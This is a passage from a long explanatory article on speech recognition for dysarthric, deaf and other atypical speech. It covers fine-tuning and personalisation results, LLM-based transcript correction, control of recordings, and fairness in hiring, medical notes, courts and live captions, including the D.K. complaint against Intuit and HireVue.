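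The organisers took as their baseline the best freely available model they could find without any fine-tuning. This was Whisper large-v2, with a word error rate of 17.82%. The newer large-v3 did worse, at 22.81%. These were the top five teams:

| Error rate | Starting model | Main additions to it |
|---|---|---|
| 8.11% | Nvidia Parakeet TDT 1.1B | Fine-tuning, cutting long recordings into sentences, averaging several saved versions of the model |
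| 10.03% | Whisper large-v3 | Fine-tuning, 15-second pieces, training on the model's own transcripts |
| 10.51% | Whisper large-v2 | AdaLoRA, filters against invented text, a planned order of training examples |
| 10.90% | Whisper large-v3 | LoRA, correction by a language model |
| 11.62% | Nvidia Parakeet RNN-T 0.6B | Fine-tuning, comparison of several network designs |

The winners came from Toyohashi University of Technology in Japan. Their leader, Kaito Takahashi, called the method "a simple approach" in the Speech Accessibility Project's account (2025). Averaging saved versions of the model may have helped because each one picks up different accidental quirks of the training data, which partly cancel out. In *Robust fine-tuning of speech recognition models via model merging*, Ducorroy and Riad (2025) found that averaging independently trained Whisper models gave 12% fewer errors than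 ordinary fine-tuning. Extra work did not guarantee a gain in the competition, where ten of the 22 teams failed to beat the baseline.

These results are for unfamiliar voices, which makes them much better evidence than most earlier work on dysarthria. However, they mainly cover Parkinson's disease. People with Parkinson's supplied about three-quarters of the audio, because the project was recruiting only them when it made most of the recordings.

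The winning system also served some speakers much worse than its averages suggest. Its average error rate was 9.6% across speakers with Parkinson's disease, with a standard deviation of 14.0 points, and 5.1% across speakers with ALS, with a standard deviation of 3.3 points. A standard deviation larger than the average means that a few speakers with Parkinson's disease had rates far above 9.6%. The scoring was also lenient, because it capped the error rate of each recording at 100% and used whichever reference transcript, with or without hesitations, gave the lower error rate.

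#### Results from 2026

The project's second challenge has a better balance of conditions. Its hidden test sets contain 66 people with ALS, 58 with cerebral palsy, 32 with Down syndrome, 24 who have had a stroke and 13 with Parkinson's disease. The main measure is the character error rate instead of the word error rate, according to the challenge's website. The challenge is one of 16 contests selected for the NeurIPS machine-learning conference, according to its August 2026 announcement.

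Nguyen, Dinh and Phan (2026), in *Fine-Tuning a Transducer for Impaired Speech*, used about 950 hours of speech from over 1,100 people to fine-tune the Parakeet model that won in 2025. On the first hidden test set, their best entry had a character error rate of 7.81%, against 15.26% for the official baseline. Its word error rate of 11.69% was higher than the winning figure from 2025, but the new test has far more people with cerebral palsy, Down syndrome and stroke, who were the hardest to transcribe in the team's own tests. Versions for live use had character error rates of about 8% on ordinary processors, with typical delays of around half a second.

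The team also sorted 124 people who were not in the training data by how badly Whisper transcribed their speech. The table gives character error rates on sentences that were new to the model.

| Whisper's character error rate | Speakers | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 5% | 37 | 2.4% | 1.9% | 20% |
| 5–15% | 38 | 5.6% | 4.0% | 27% |
| 15–30% | 23 | 17.0% | 10.9% | 36% |
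| 30% or more | 26 | 51.9% | 30.6% | 41% |

Group fine-tuning helped the hardest-to-recognise speakers most by any measure of the gap, but almost a third of the characters in their transcripts were still wrong.

Fine-tuning on one condition may also help people with others. *Universal Speech Disorder Recognition* describes a version of Whisper, fine-tuned on speech from about 600 stroke patients, that beat the original on a range of other speech disorders. This matters because many adaptation methods assume that the user's disorder is already known, and diagnosing it requires an expert, as Müller-Eberstein, Yee and colleagues (2024) point out.

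#### Sentences the model has met before

Most of the recordings in the project's collection are prompts that many people read, so a fine-tuned model can learn the prompts as well as the voices. Nguyen and colleagues measured the difference on people the model had never heard:

| Sentences | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Also in the training data | 16.2% | 2.6% | 84% |
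| New | 9.9% | 6.4% | 35% |

The sentences in the training data were harder for the original model than new ones, partly because many are short commands. After fine-tuning, they were much easier than new ones. Testing on them would therefore make fine-tuning look more than twice as effective as it is for someone dictating a letter.

People who mostly give a fixed set of commands benefit when the model learns the exact sentences they recorded for training. The model's character error rate was 0.75% on other recordings of sentences that the same person had already recorded for training. Someone who wants "turn on the light" to be recognized reliably can record that exact sentence.

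### Personalisation

A personal model is trained on one person's speech. It suits atypical speech because people with the same diagnosis can sound very different, while one person's speech usually has patterns that relatives learn to follow.

#### Five minutes of speech

Fine-tuning can adapt a recogniser to accented or dysarthric speech with little recorded speech. In *Personalizing ASR for Dysarthric and Accented Speech with Limited Data*, Shor, Emanuel and colleagues (2019) started from recognisers trained on thousands of hours of typical speech. They fine-tuned them on recordings from 67 people with ALS, about 36 hours in total, and 20 non-native English speakers, about an hour each. Errors fell by 62% for the people with ALS and 35% for the non-native speakers. The error rate reached 10% for mild dysarthria and 20% for more serious cases. The first five minutes of recordings produced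 71% of the improvement.

In *Project Euphonia's Personalized Speech Recognition for Non-Standard Speech*, Shor and Emanuel (2019) report that the standard model transcribed "Come right back please" as "Cameras object". With one of their two network designs, adjusting just two layers achieved 91% of the improvement for speakers with ALS. Those layers were mostly close to the audio input, which suggests that the main problem was unfamiliar sounds. But the test sentences were short and grammatically simple, without the "um"s of ordinary talk, and the researchers warned that the figures might not carry over to more general tasks.

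#### Personal models against human listeners

Project Euphonia repeated the experiment on a larger scale. In *Automatic Speech Recognition of Disordered Speech* (Green, MacDonald and colleagues, 2021), 432 people with a range of conditions each recorded at least 300 short phrases at home. The median error rate was 4.6% for models personalised for each speaker and 31% for a recogniser built for typical speech. For people with severe speech impairments, personalisation cut the median error rate on home commands such as "Turn on the TV" from about 89% to 13%.

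The personal models also made fewer errors than speech professionals who transcribed 30 recordings of each person, and their advantage grew with the severity of the impairment. The comparison favoured the models, because each had trained on hundreds of recordings of the speaker and the phrases came from a limited range of topics. Professionals who had spent weeks with a speaker might have done much better. The result shows that speech that a trained stranger cannot understand can still contain enough information to recover the words.

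Some people gained much less. Cerebral palsy was the hardest cause of dysarthria to model. People with mild impairments who got poor results had usually recorded fewer phrases or recorded in noisier places, so recording in a quiet room may help as much as recording more phrases.

#### How many recordings are enough?

Project Euphonia asked most participants for 1,500 recordings, but 50 short ones can be enough to personalize a model for commands. *On-Device Personalization of Automatic Speech Recognition Models for Disordered Speech* (2021) tested this on 100 people, doing all the training on the user's own device. The median person's error rate fell by 71%, and the success rate of home commands rose from 40% to 81%.

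*Personalized Automatic Speech Recognition Trained on Small Disordered Speech Datasets* (2021) set targets for word error rate in advance. The target for home commands was 15%, which corresponded to about 80% of commands working on Google Assistant. Of the 195 people in the study, 79% reached this target with 18 to 20 minutes of speech. For conversation, the researchers assumed that a rate of 20% would be useful but did not test this.

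Longer and more varied speech takes more data. Huber and Kernahan collected 92 hours of reading from one person with dysarthria, plus 8.8 hours that the person had corrected while using a mobile app:

| Training data | Error rate, reading | Error rate, speech from the app |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 hours | 15.8% | – |
| 22.5 hours | 10.7% | 16.1% |
| All recordings, including corrections | 9.7% | 7.8% |

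Expanding the training data from 22.5 hours to more than four times that amount improved recognition of read speech by one percentage point. The error rate on the app recordings halved, probably because the training data now included how the person talked while using the app. Condado and Lobo also cite evidence that personal models do worse in conversation, and that adding conversational recordings helps notably.

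Starting from a better model can reduce the number of recordings needed from each person. *Idiosyncratic Versus Normative Modeling of Atypical Speech Recognition* (2025) fine-tuned Whisper's small model on a group of people with dysarthria and then on the individual. With 128 recordings from the individual, this worked better than skipping the group stage and using 256. Choosing which sentences a person records can also help. *Error-driven Fixed-Budget ASR Personalization for Accented Speakers* (2021) presents a selection method that improves a model more than using the same number of randomly chosen sentences.

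A newer method needs no separate training for each user. Agarwal, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Universal Personalizer*, trained one model at Google DeepMind to adapt to a speaker using a few of their recordings, supplied along with the speech to transcribe. Its error rate on Project Euphonia's recordings was 13.9%, against 17.5% for a model that does not adapt to the speaker. On the 2025 challenge's two test sets, its error rates were 5.3% and 9.49%, better than the winner's on one and slightly worse on the other. A company could run one model for everyone instead of storing one for each customer.

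#### Two people who can now use their own voices

Condado recorded about 3 hours and 22 minutes of European Portuguese sentences for training, in his office with a webcam microphone. His collaborator Fernando Lobo wrote 100 test sentences without seeing the training ones, and Condado recorded them on a different day. Fine-tuning large-v3 cut its word error rate on the test sentences from 30.4% to 12.4%. Many of the remaining errors are single wrong sounds that a listener can work out from context.

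He then built AVoz, a phone app that transcribes his speech and repeats it in a synthetic voice after an average of 1.85 seconds. He uses it to order coffee and to explain research ideas to people who can't understand his speech. Before this he had to type, which is slow for him because of his cerebral palsy. The app is noticeably less accurate in noisy places, and the measured figures come from one person reading in a quiet room.

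*Personalized Automatic Speech Recognition for a Dysarthric and Tracheostomic Speaker* (Nadrchal, Swain and colleagues, 2026) describes a model for a Czech speaker with severe dysarthria and a permanent opening in the windpipe, whom untrained listeners can't understand. The researchers recorded 33 hours in staged conversations, which were meant to be more engaging than reading lists. Their model, based on one of Whisper's smallest versions, made half as many character errors as the original. It also recognised isolated utterances more accurately than the speaker's own assistants did on average. This is a stricter test than a comparison with strangers, although the assistants normally rely on context that isolated utterances lack.

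### What happens to typical speech?

Fine-tuning changes parameters that the model also uses for other speakers, so it can make the model worse at tasks the new data doesn't cover. This is called catastrophic forgetting. For example, when Zolkepli trained Whisper to invent less text, it became less accurate in other languages.

The risk depends on the method. Tobin and colleagues found no significant loss, probably because impaired speech was a small part of a large mixture of training data. Nguyen and colleagues found slightly better results after fine-tuning for the speakers who were easiest to recognise, but those speakers also had impairments and the difference was within the margin of error.

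Forgetting hardly matters in a dictation app that only one person uses, but it does matter for captions of a dinner conversation between that person and their family. With LoRA, the software could apply the personal correction only to that person's voice. It would have to identify who is speaking, though, which recognisers still do poorly when people talk over each other.

### Synthetic speech

If recording is exhausting for speakers, developers can generate some of the training audio. They adapt a text-to-speech program to imitate dysarthric speech, have a language model write sentences, and train the recogniser on the resulting audio. The sentences serve as correct transcripts, which helps because people find dysarthric speech hard to transcribe.

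The measured gains from synthetic speech are modest. In *Personalized Fine-Tuning with Controllable Synthetic Speech from LLM-Generated Transcripts*, it removed at most about 7% of the errors that remained after personalised fine-tuning. Nguyen and colleagues halved the baseline's error rate without any synthetic speech. It may help more when real recordings are very scarce. *Improved Dysarthric Speech to Text Conversion via TTS Personalization* used it to keep a large model from overfitting to a single Hungarian speaker, and describes the result as good enough for real use. Nadrchal and colleagues trained first on simulations of speech produced through an opening in the windpipe, then on the speaker's own recordings.

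Synthetic speech can only reproduce the features its developers managed to capture. In Tay and colleagues' benchmark, Whisper did far worse on real children's speech than on synthetic children's speech, which shows how much the synthetic version can leave out. Synthetic audio is therefore a reasonable supplement to training data, but it is a poor basis for testing.

### Correcting the transcript with a language model

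A language model can also edit the recogniser's output, using context to infer what the speaker meant. For example, it may change "how many rafelles" to "how many refills". This method needs no further recordings from the speaker and can be very effective on familiar material, but it can also replace the speaker's actual words with more likely ones.

Hernandez, Arias-Vergara and colleagues measured both effects in *Confidence-Guided Error Correction for Disordered Speech Recognition* (2025). They fine-tuned Meta's LLaMA 3.1 on 130,000 pairs of machine and correct transcripts from the Speech Accessibility Project, then tested it on new speakers. The table gives word error rates for transcripts by a small Parakeet model.

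| Test recordings | No correction | Plain correction | Correction with confidence scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project sentences that many participants read | 15.6% | 4.7% | 5.0% |
| Project sentences particular to one participant | 9.9% | 10.6% | 9.5% |
| TORGO, mild to moderate dysarthria | 10.8% | 20.0% | 10.6% |

The plain version removed 70% of the errors on shared prompts, which it had probably memorised, but nearly doubled the errors on TORGO. In one case the recogniser correctly transcribed "cub bear teased his papa", but the language model changed "teased" to "asked". Forms of "ask" appeared 424 times in its training data, and forms of "tease" seven times.

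The remedy that Hernandez and colleagues propose is to tell the language model how sure the recogniser was of each word. They base this on entropy, a measure of how widely the recogniser spread its probability over possible tokens. In its simplest form,

confidence = 1 + (1 / ln V) Σ pᵥ ln pᵥ

where V is the number of tokens in the vocabulary and pᵥ is the probability of each one. The result is 1 if the recogniser put all its probability on a single token and 0 if it spread it evenly. "Teased" had a score of 0.99, and the language model left it alone once it had that information.

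This prevented the damage on TORGO and kept nearly all of the benefit on shared prompts. On the other two sets, the gains over no correction were only about half a percentage point for individual sentences and a quarter of a point for TORGO. Even with the scores, the model improved 24% of the less certain transcripts of individual sentences but made 12% worse. Single words also give the model no surrounding context to use. La Quatra, Koudounas and colleagues (2025) found in *Exploring Generative Error Correction for Dysarthric Speech Recognition* that correction helped with structured and spontaneous speech but did poorly on single words.

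A wrong correction is worse than an ordinary mishearing when a machine speaks the result aloud. *Re-Sonance* (2026) describes a system for live meetings that passes dysarthric speech through a recogniser, a language model and a synthetic voice. If the language model smooths "I can't accept this" into something else, colleagues hear a fluent sentence the speaker never chose. Condado can hear what AVoz says and repeat himself if it is wrong, which is a good minimum for any such product, though a person with aphasia may be less able to catch the error.

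### Products people can use now

Google offers an Android app, Project Relate, for people whose speech others find hard to understand. Users record 500 phrases and the app builds a personal model within days, according to Barnett Reports' *Project Euphonia + Tab 4 redesign* (2026), an unofficial summary. Google also publishes a toolkit that developers can use to collect recordings and train personal models in other languages. Condado and Lobo note that the toolkit uses Google's cloud services by default and is aimed at programmers rather than the people who would use the result. Apple added a setting called Listen for Atypical Speech to the iPhone in 2024.

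People with some technical skill can also build their own speech recogniser. Condado and Lobo published their code, settings and recording instructions, and estimate that it takes a few hours of recordings and a couple of days of computing. They used a Mac Studio with 64 gigabytes of memory. Nobody has yet shown that a person without their expertise can repeat it.

### Who controls the recordings?

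A recording of impaired speech can reveal a person's health as well as their identity. Condado and Lobo point out that European data protection law puts health information in a special category with stricter rules. Projects that collect such speech have made very different choices about consent, pay and access.

In 2019, Google invited adults to donate recordings to Project Euphonia. Google Research does not share the recordings with outside teams or companies. This limits how many organisations hold them, but it also prevents outsiders from checking Google's results or building competing products, and Google alone decides which products benefit. Google now directs would-be contributors to the Speech Accessibility Project.

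The Speech Accessibility Project recruits paid volunteers with the help of patient organisations, and the University of Illinois's ethics board approved its procedures. The project shares its training recordings with any organisation that signs a data use agreement, and approval takes two to four weeks. Around 40 parties signed up for its 2025 challenge. Sharing the recordings spreads the benefits quickly, because a small team could fine-tune a free model and halve its error rate. It also makes it harder for contributors to withdraw, because dozens of organisations would have to delete their copies, and nobody can easily remove one person's influence from a model already trained on their voice.

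StammerTalk's volunteers had the most say over what data to collect and why. Community control is the best protection against a dataset that serves only its buyers, but it depends on a lot of unpaid work.

Condado and Lobo avoid sharing recordings altogether. AVoz sends audio over an encrypted connection to Condado's own computer, and no other company receives it. They criticise projects in which disabled people only contribute data, sometimes without being able to use the results. They also quote the accessibility researcher Jacob Wobbrock's 2026 concern that disabled people may have to give up more privacy than others to benefit from AI. Someone with typical speech can use Whisper without first recording anything for it.

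Private recordings help only the person who made them. Nadrchal and colleagues published all 33 hours of their speaker's recordings, so other researchers can use them for a language with little such data. But the speaker can't withdraw the recordings now that they are public, and anyone could use them to build a convincing imitation of their voice.

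## When deployment is fair

The same recogniser can be fair to use in one service and unfair in another. A wrong word in a searchable archive of radio programmes wastes a few seconds, but one in a police report can affect someone's court case, and that person may never see the transcript. Markl and Lai, in *Context-sensitive evaluation of automatic speech recognition*, argue that evaluators should consider how people use a system and how they experience it.

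### Speakers and readers

Live captions involve people whose speech the software transcribes and people who read the captions. Many readers are deaf or hard of hearing, and some also speak in the same conversations. Captions can serve the same person well as a reader but badly as a speaker, or the reverse.

Suppose ten people speak equally often in a captioned meeting. Nine are hearing, and the software gets 5% of their words wrong. The tenth is a deaf woman, and it gets 53% of her words wrong, the average for d/Deaf and hard-of-hearing speakers in Zhao and colleagues' tests. The captions' average error rate is just under 10%, which might satisfy the buyer. The woman can follow her colleagues with the captions, but another deaf attendee who relies on them can't follow her.

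Something similar reportedly happened at Intuit, the American company that makes TurboTax. *Complaint of Discrimination* (2025), which the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and other groups filed with two government agencies, concerns a Deaf employee, D.K., who answered customers' tax questions by reading automatic captions of their speech and replying aloud. Intuit had refused her request for a human captioner. Intuit also used software to check how closely staff followed their scripts. According to the complaint, the software didn't recognise all her words because of her deaf accent, and wrongly reported that she was departing from the script.

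A change that helps in one role may not help in the other. A newer model might caption hearing colleagues almost perfectly but caption the deaf woman's speech no better than before. She might need a model adapted to her speech, a colleague who repeats her words, or a way to type into the captions.

### The argument against speech-only services

A service is speech-only if it leaves people no route except the recogniser. An employer might require applicants to answer questions aloud to a machine, for example, or a university might offer deaf students automatic captions and nothing else. The argument that this is unfair has four premises:

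1. Recognition errors change outcomes that matter to people.
2. The errors fall more heavily on some groups than on others.
3. The difference has nothing to do with what those people are entitled to.
4. A workable alternative exists.

If all four premises are true, the provider is giving some people a worse result for an irrelevant reason and could have avoided it. The fourth premise makes the provider responsible, because without an alternative the worse result would be a misfortune that better technology might one day fix. Whether the premises hold depends on the service.

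#### Do errors change outcomes?

The strongest evidence against the first premise comes from Hickman, Langer and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Speech Recognition Bias in Personnel Selection*. They took two sets of mock video interviews, with 1,014 and 414 people, and transcribed each interview once by hand and once with each of four recognisers. They then trained models to score the interviews from each kind of transcript. The commercial recognisers were biased in nearly all the comparisons by second-language status, race and gender, but this did not lead to meaningful bias in the interview scores.

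This is likely because a scoring model draws on hundreds of words, so a few scattered errors don't change the substance of an answer. Similarly, Cornell and colleagues' poor meeting transcripts could still yield good summaries.

The result is reassuring for second-language speakers whose transcripts are somewhat worse than average, but it is little evidence about deaf applicants, who were not among the groups compared. Errors that do no harm at a rate of 15% could do great harm at 86%, the rate Zhao and colleagues found for the least intelligible d/Deaf speakers. Hickman and colleagues also checked whether the models widened the gaps already in the observed scores. If those scores were unfair, a model could reproduce the unfairness and still pass this check.

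The premise is much easier to defend where single words matter, as in a dosage instruction.

#### Are the errors unequal, and could they be equal?

The second premise is the best supported, including by companies' own figures. In an explainability statement, HireVue, which sells video interviewing software, gave an average word error rate below 10% for English speakers in the United States. The rate for non-native speakers was 12% to 22%, depending on their country of origin, and was highest for speakers from China. A later leaflet, Hirevue (2025), claims "near-human accuracy on a variety of accents and dialects", although the company had estimated the human error rate at 5% to 10%.

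Error rates also leave out people whose speech a system does not attempt to transcribe. *Decolonizing Linguistic Policies in Automated Speech Recognition* (2026) gives the example of speakers of Wolof, Igbo or Haitian Creole, whose languages a system may not support. A fairness audit would record no errors for them because there would be no transcripts to score.

Equal error rates may be impossible, because if a speaker's "two" and "do" sound identical, the recording may not contain enough information to separate them. But current gaps in error rates are a poor guide to this limit, since Green and colleagues' personalized models recognized words that trained professionals could not make out.

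The argument does not depend on equal error rates. One recogniser in the previous comparison had an error rate of 5% for 95 people and 50% for five with slurred speech, an average of 7.25%. If human transcribers could reach 8% for those five, the average would fall to 5.15% without any change to the recogniser. The provider can therefore close most of the gap in service between the two groups even if the recogniser's own error rates remain unequal.

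*Toward Fair Speech Technologies* (2026), a survey of the field, reports that researchers have most often defined fairness as equal performance. It also describes broader definitions that cover whether a system perpetuates stereotypes or erases marginalised identities. Fairness also depends on whether people have access to an alternative, which error rates can't measure.

#### What are people entitled to?

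The third premise is nearly always true in hospitals and courts, because a patient's claim to treatment and a witness's claim to an accurate record do not depend on how clearly they speak.

Fairness is harder to judge in employment, because being understood is part of some jobs. Recognisers and human listeners differ, so an employer can't assume that customers will struggle to understand an applicant whom the software can't follow. According to the complaint, customers who spoke to D.K. on the phone gave her positive ratings while the script software marked her down. An employer who wants to know whether customers can understand someone should ask people to listen, and only if the job involves speaking to customers.

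#### Is there a workable alternative?

The alternatives include human captioners, sign language interpreters, typed answers and a conversation with a person. Each has drawbacks, and critics of the argument make three good points about them.

People make mistakes too, and can be biased. In *Testifying While Black* (2019), Jones, Kalbfeld and colleagues tested court reporters in Philadelphia on recordings of African American English. The reporters held certificates requiring an accuracy of at least 95%, but transcribed only about 60% of the sentences correctly. Some of their errors changed who had done what. Replacing a recogniser with a person therefore does not guarantee a fair record, and a provider should compare the two on the same speakers. In a live conversation, however, a person can ask the speaker to repeat a sentence, an advantage that tests on recordings don't measure.

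Waiting for better technology would deprive people who benefit from automatic captions now. These captions cost little and start at once, whereas a human captioner has to be booked. A deaf employee with ten meetings a week might have a captioner for two and, without automatic captions, nothing for the other eight. This is a strong objection to banning automatic captions until they work for everyone, but it does not justify refusing a captioner to someone who asks for one.

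The third point is cost. HireVue has argued that human transcription is too expensive and too slow for millions of interview answers. That is probably true, but few applicants would need it. If an employer collects 10,000 interviews of 20 minutes each and 1% of applicants ask for a human transcript, that leaves about 33 hours of audio to transcribe.

An alternative also has to be safe to request. D.K. feared that asking to skip the HireVue interview would hurt her chances, so she did not ask. The invitation gave an address for technical support but did not mention accommodations for disabled people. If an employer offers every applicant a choice of formats, disabled applicants do not have to disclose a disability to get an alternative.

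### Hiring interviews and the HireVue complaint

In a recorded interview, applicants answer set questions on video without an interviewer present. If the employer pays for automatic scoring, a speech recogniser transcribes the answers, a language model analyses the text, and another model turns the analysis into scores for skills such as communication. Applicants never see the transcript, so they can't correct it.

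D.K. is Pawnee and Deaf, and communicates in English and American Sign Language. She began working seasonally for Intuit in late 2019. When the script software marked her down, supervisors told her they could not measure that part of her work more accurately, and moved her from phone calls to text chat. She still earned a bonus every year, and in 2021 Intuit promoted her to a job advising a team of about 400 tax associates. In 2023 she warned the head of Intuit's accessibility team that HireVue interviews might exclude disabled applicants.

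A manager encouraged her to apply for the next post, and in June 2024 Intuit invited her to a HireVue interview. She asked for a human captioner because she knew HireVue did not subtitle all its spoken questions. Intuit replied that she could switch on subtitles in the software. When she started the interview, she found no such option, so she used her web browser's automatic captions, which made more mistakes when the interviewer used complicated words. The assessment had about a dozen video questions and took her around three hours.

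Intuit rejected her in August. In September she received a feedback email telling her to give more concise answers and "practice active listening". In an account that the ACLU of Oklahoma published, she called that comment "deeply offensive".

Public Justice (2025), one of the organisations representing D.K., announced the complaint on 19 March 2025. The complaint went to the Colorado Civil Rights Division and the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces laws against discrimination at work. Her lawyers accuse both companies of disability and race discrimination. They argue that HireVue's transcripts are likely to be very inaccurate for deaf speakers and less accurate for Indigenous speakers of English.

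#### What the companies replied

Both companies told the trade publication HR Dive that the complaint was "entirely without merit". HireVue's chief executive, Jeremy Friedman, said, "Intuit did not use a HireVue AI-based assessment." An Intuit spokesperson said the company provides reasonable accommodations to all candidates.

If Friedman is right, errors in HireVue's transcripts could not have lowered D.K.'s score, and the central claim about speech recognition fails. The claim about captions would still stand, because it does not depend on how Intuit assessed her answers. The older allegation about Intuit's own script software would also stand.

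There is little public evidence that a machine scored the interview. D.K. inferred it from the feedback email's return address and generic wording. Her lawyers support their claims about accuracy mainly with general research, including Zhao and colleagues' tests of Amazon, Microsoft, Google and OpenAI systems. Hirevue's *AI Readiness Guide* names a different supplier, Rev.ai, and puts its average error rate in English below 10%. Mujtaba and colleagues measured a higher rate, 26.3%, for Rev.ai's system on people who stutter, but they tested no deaf speakers. Comparing D.K.'s recorded answers with any transcript that exists would provide better evidence than these studies.

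Neither agency appears to have announced a decision. Public Justice's page on the case, *D.K. v. Intuit/Hirevue*, listed no outcome as of November 2025. Federal law keeps EEOC charges confidential, so the case could have ended without the public knowing.

The ACLU has since turned to other companies, and in October 2026 it asked California's Civil Rights Department to investigate Criteria Corporation, which sells hiring tests (ACLU, 2026). The complaint focuses on a test of emotional intelligence that resembles diagnostic tests for autism. The ACLU also argues that Criteria's AI video interviews may work worse for disabled applicants and people with accents.

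#### What disabled applicants object to

Applicants' objections go beyond accuracy. *Surveilling Suitability* (Kameswaran, Hong and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 19 disabled job seekers in the United States, nine of whom had taken an AI interview. A few liked choosing when and where to record their answers, but most comments were very negative. Participants said they could not ask what a question meant, explain how their disability affected an answer, or find out whether the workplace would treat them well. One participant with a cognitive disability considered being able to ask for clarification a critical accommodation.

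None of the participants was listed as deaf, and only one reported a speech-related disability. The researchers also showed participants how such systems might assess facial expressions and tone of voice, which probably encouraged criticism. HireVue said in 2021 that it had stopped analysing faces. Still, the complaints about missing context would apply even if the recogniser transcribed every word correctly.

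*A Brave New World of Hiring* (Avery, Ip and colleagues, 2026), which reports a field experiment with over 3,000 applicants, points out that human interviewers are inconsistent. Scored interviews may therefore be defensible for most applicants, especially given Hickman and colleagues' results, but they are hard to defend as the only option for someone whose words the recogniser mostly gets wrong.

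### Medical notes

A patient usually has little say in how a clinic writes its notes. An AI scribe, such as Nabla's, drafts them from a recording of the consultation. The main danger for most patients is that the doctor overlooks an error that reads naturally, like the invented text that the Associated Press reported in Whisper transcripts.

An AI scribe would make more errors with a patient who has severe dysarthria, and having the doctor write the notes instead is unusually easy. The doctor is already in the room, can ask the patient to repeat something, and used to write notes without the software. A clinic could tell doctors to switch off the scribe whenever it is clearly failing. According to Axios' *AI can't hear everyone equally* (2025), some hospitals have people check AI scribes' transcripts.

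An AI scribe saves a doctor little time with a patient whose speech the software can't transcribe, because the doctor has to correct most of the note. Defenders of scribes can argue that tired doctors also leave things out, and that time saved on notes is time for patients. Those are reasons to use scribes in general, but not for such a patient.

Patients may also read the output of speech recognition. If a hospital gives a deaf patient a tablet with automatic captions instead of an interpreter, and the captions drop a "not", the patient may go home and follow the wrong instruction without the doctor ever seeing the error. Clinicians' checks on their notes do not prevent this.

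### Courts and policing

Court transcripts are the official record, and appeal judges may rely on them instead of rehearing the witnesses. The Philadelphia study suggests that human court reporters already misrepresent speakers of African American English. Recognisers may have narrowed the gap in error rates between Black and white speakers since 2020, but Whisper still appeared to invent text in some of the Supreme Court hearings that Atwany and colleagues tested.

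Neither a court reporter nor a speech recogniser is safe as the sole source of the court record. Keeping the audio and letting either side challenge the transcript before a judge relies on it is safer. Costs are manageable because only disputed passages need a second listener, ideally one who knows the dialect.

Police reports get less scrutiny than medical notes. Axon, an American maker of body cameras, sells Draft One, which turns camera audio into a draft report that an officer edits and signs. A doctor checking a note usually wants the same thing as the patient, but an officer and a suspect may disagree about what the suspect said. If the software drops "didn't" from a suspect's denial, the suspect is best placed to notice but has no part in checking the draft.

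A California law that took effect in January 2026 requires police departments to disclose when officers have used AI to write a report, and to keep the first draft. A defence lawyer can then compare the draft with the final report and the recording, which makes it easier to tell whether an error came from the software or the officer.

People who don't speak the recogniser's language well face a further risk. If they speak a language the software doesn't cover, it may transcribe their words as a language it does cover. An interpreter is the proper alternative, as it was before police had the software.

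### Live captions

Captions are the clearest case for using imperfect speech recognition. A deaf student who has no captioner for an informal seminar is much better off with captions with a 10% error rate than with no captions. Readers can also spot many ordinary errors, though they can't spot invented text.

Automatic captions that are adequate in one setting may be inadequate for a medical lecture or a disciplinary hearing. Whether they are good enough depends on what the reader has to do with them, and the reader is usually the best judge of that. A university can offer automatic captions by default and a human captioner on request, without requiring the student to prove that the software failed. The hardest case is a meeting called at an hour's notice, when no captioner may be free. Automatic captions are then reasonable, as long as the organiser also shares a written summary and makes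 no important decisions until the deaf participant has had time to read it.

Organisers also need a plan for deaf people who speak. One method is revoicing, in which somebody who understands the speaker repeats the words for the recogniser. In DeVries and colleagues' study, participants rated a version of this about as usable as speaking to Alexa directly. Revoicing requires a second person and adds some delay, and the speaker has to trust that person to repeat the words faithfully. Anyone who would rather type should be able to, and the moderator should wait for the text.

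Cost explains why organisations treat automatic captions as sufficient once they have them. Intuit allegedly did this when it refused D.K. a captioner for customer calls. Automatic captions can thus give access to people who had no captions and still reduce it for someone who used to have a captioner.

### The work of being understood

Word error rate does not measure the effort users make to keep it low. For *I Don't Think These Devices Are Very Culturally Sensitive* (2021), Mengesha, Heldreth and colleagues had African American users keep diaries of their experiences with voice technology. Errors made participants think about their race and where they came from, and feel that the technology was not built for them. They also changed the way they spoke to get better results. *A Review of Speech-centric Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2022) highlights the study's methods for capturing users'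 feelings.

A diary study can't show how common these reactions are, but other research describes similar experiences. *Toward Responsible ASR for African American English Speakers* (2025), a review, cites findings that people can experience a recogniser's errors as a microaggression, a small slight connected with their race. The disabled job seekers whom Kameswaran and colleagues interviewed described hiding their disabilities by controlling their gestures and tone and rehearsing their answers. A blind participant asked, "Why should someone who is disabled have to accommodate the norms of non-disabled?"

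Some of the extra work can be estimated. Suppose a person speaks 150 words a minute, types 45, and needs five seconds to correct each error. Dictating a word takes 0.4 seconds and typing it takes 1.33, so dictation saves 0.93 seconds per word before corrections. The break-even error rate is

(1.33 − 0.4) / 5 ≈ 19%

Above that error rate, the person would finish sooner by typing. If someone with cerebral palsy speaks 75 words a minute, types ten, and needs eight seconds per correction, the break-even rate becomes (6 − 0.8) / 8, or 65%. These speeds are illustrative, but they show why a transcript that is useless to one person may be worth having for another. A provider that set a single accuracy threshold and withdrew dictation from everyone below it would harm some of the people it meant to protect.

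The people affected have had little influence over what researchers count as fair. *Toward Responsible ASR for African American English Speakers* found hardly any machine-learning papers in which communities helped define fairness or led an audit. *Unheard in the Digital Age* (2026) argues that the exclusion of people with atypical speech is a political issue rather than a personal one, and calls for developers to design systems with these communities. Participation is most useful for deciding which alternatives to offer, since people know what they find tiring or humiliating. It can't replace testing, because the people a system transcribes worst may not volunteer.

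### What the law requires

American and European law regulates services that use speech recognition but mostly sets no limits on the software's error rate. The strictest duties concern access for disabled people.

#### Disability law in the United States

The Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA) requires employers with at least 15 workers to make reasonable accommodations for disabled applicants and staff unless doing so would cause undue hardship. They must also choose and run tests so that the results reflect the skills being tested and not an applicant's impaired hearing or speech, unless the test is meant to measure hearing or speaking. D.K.'s lawyers rely on both duties. The second closely matches the third premise of the fairness argument.

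Separate parts of the ADA require public bodies and businesses open to the public, including courts, police forces and hospitals, to communicate effectively with deaf people, for example through interpreters or live captioning. State and local bodies must give primary consideration to the method the person asks for. Private businesses should consult the person but can choose another method if it is effective. The rules set no accuracy figure for automatic captions, so a hospital that relies on them risks breaking the law if they are not good enough for the conversation.

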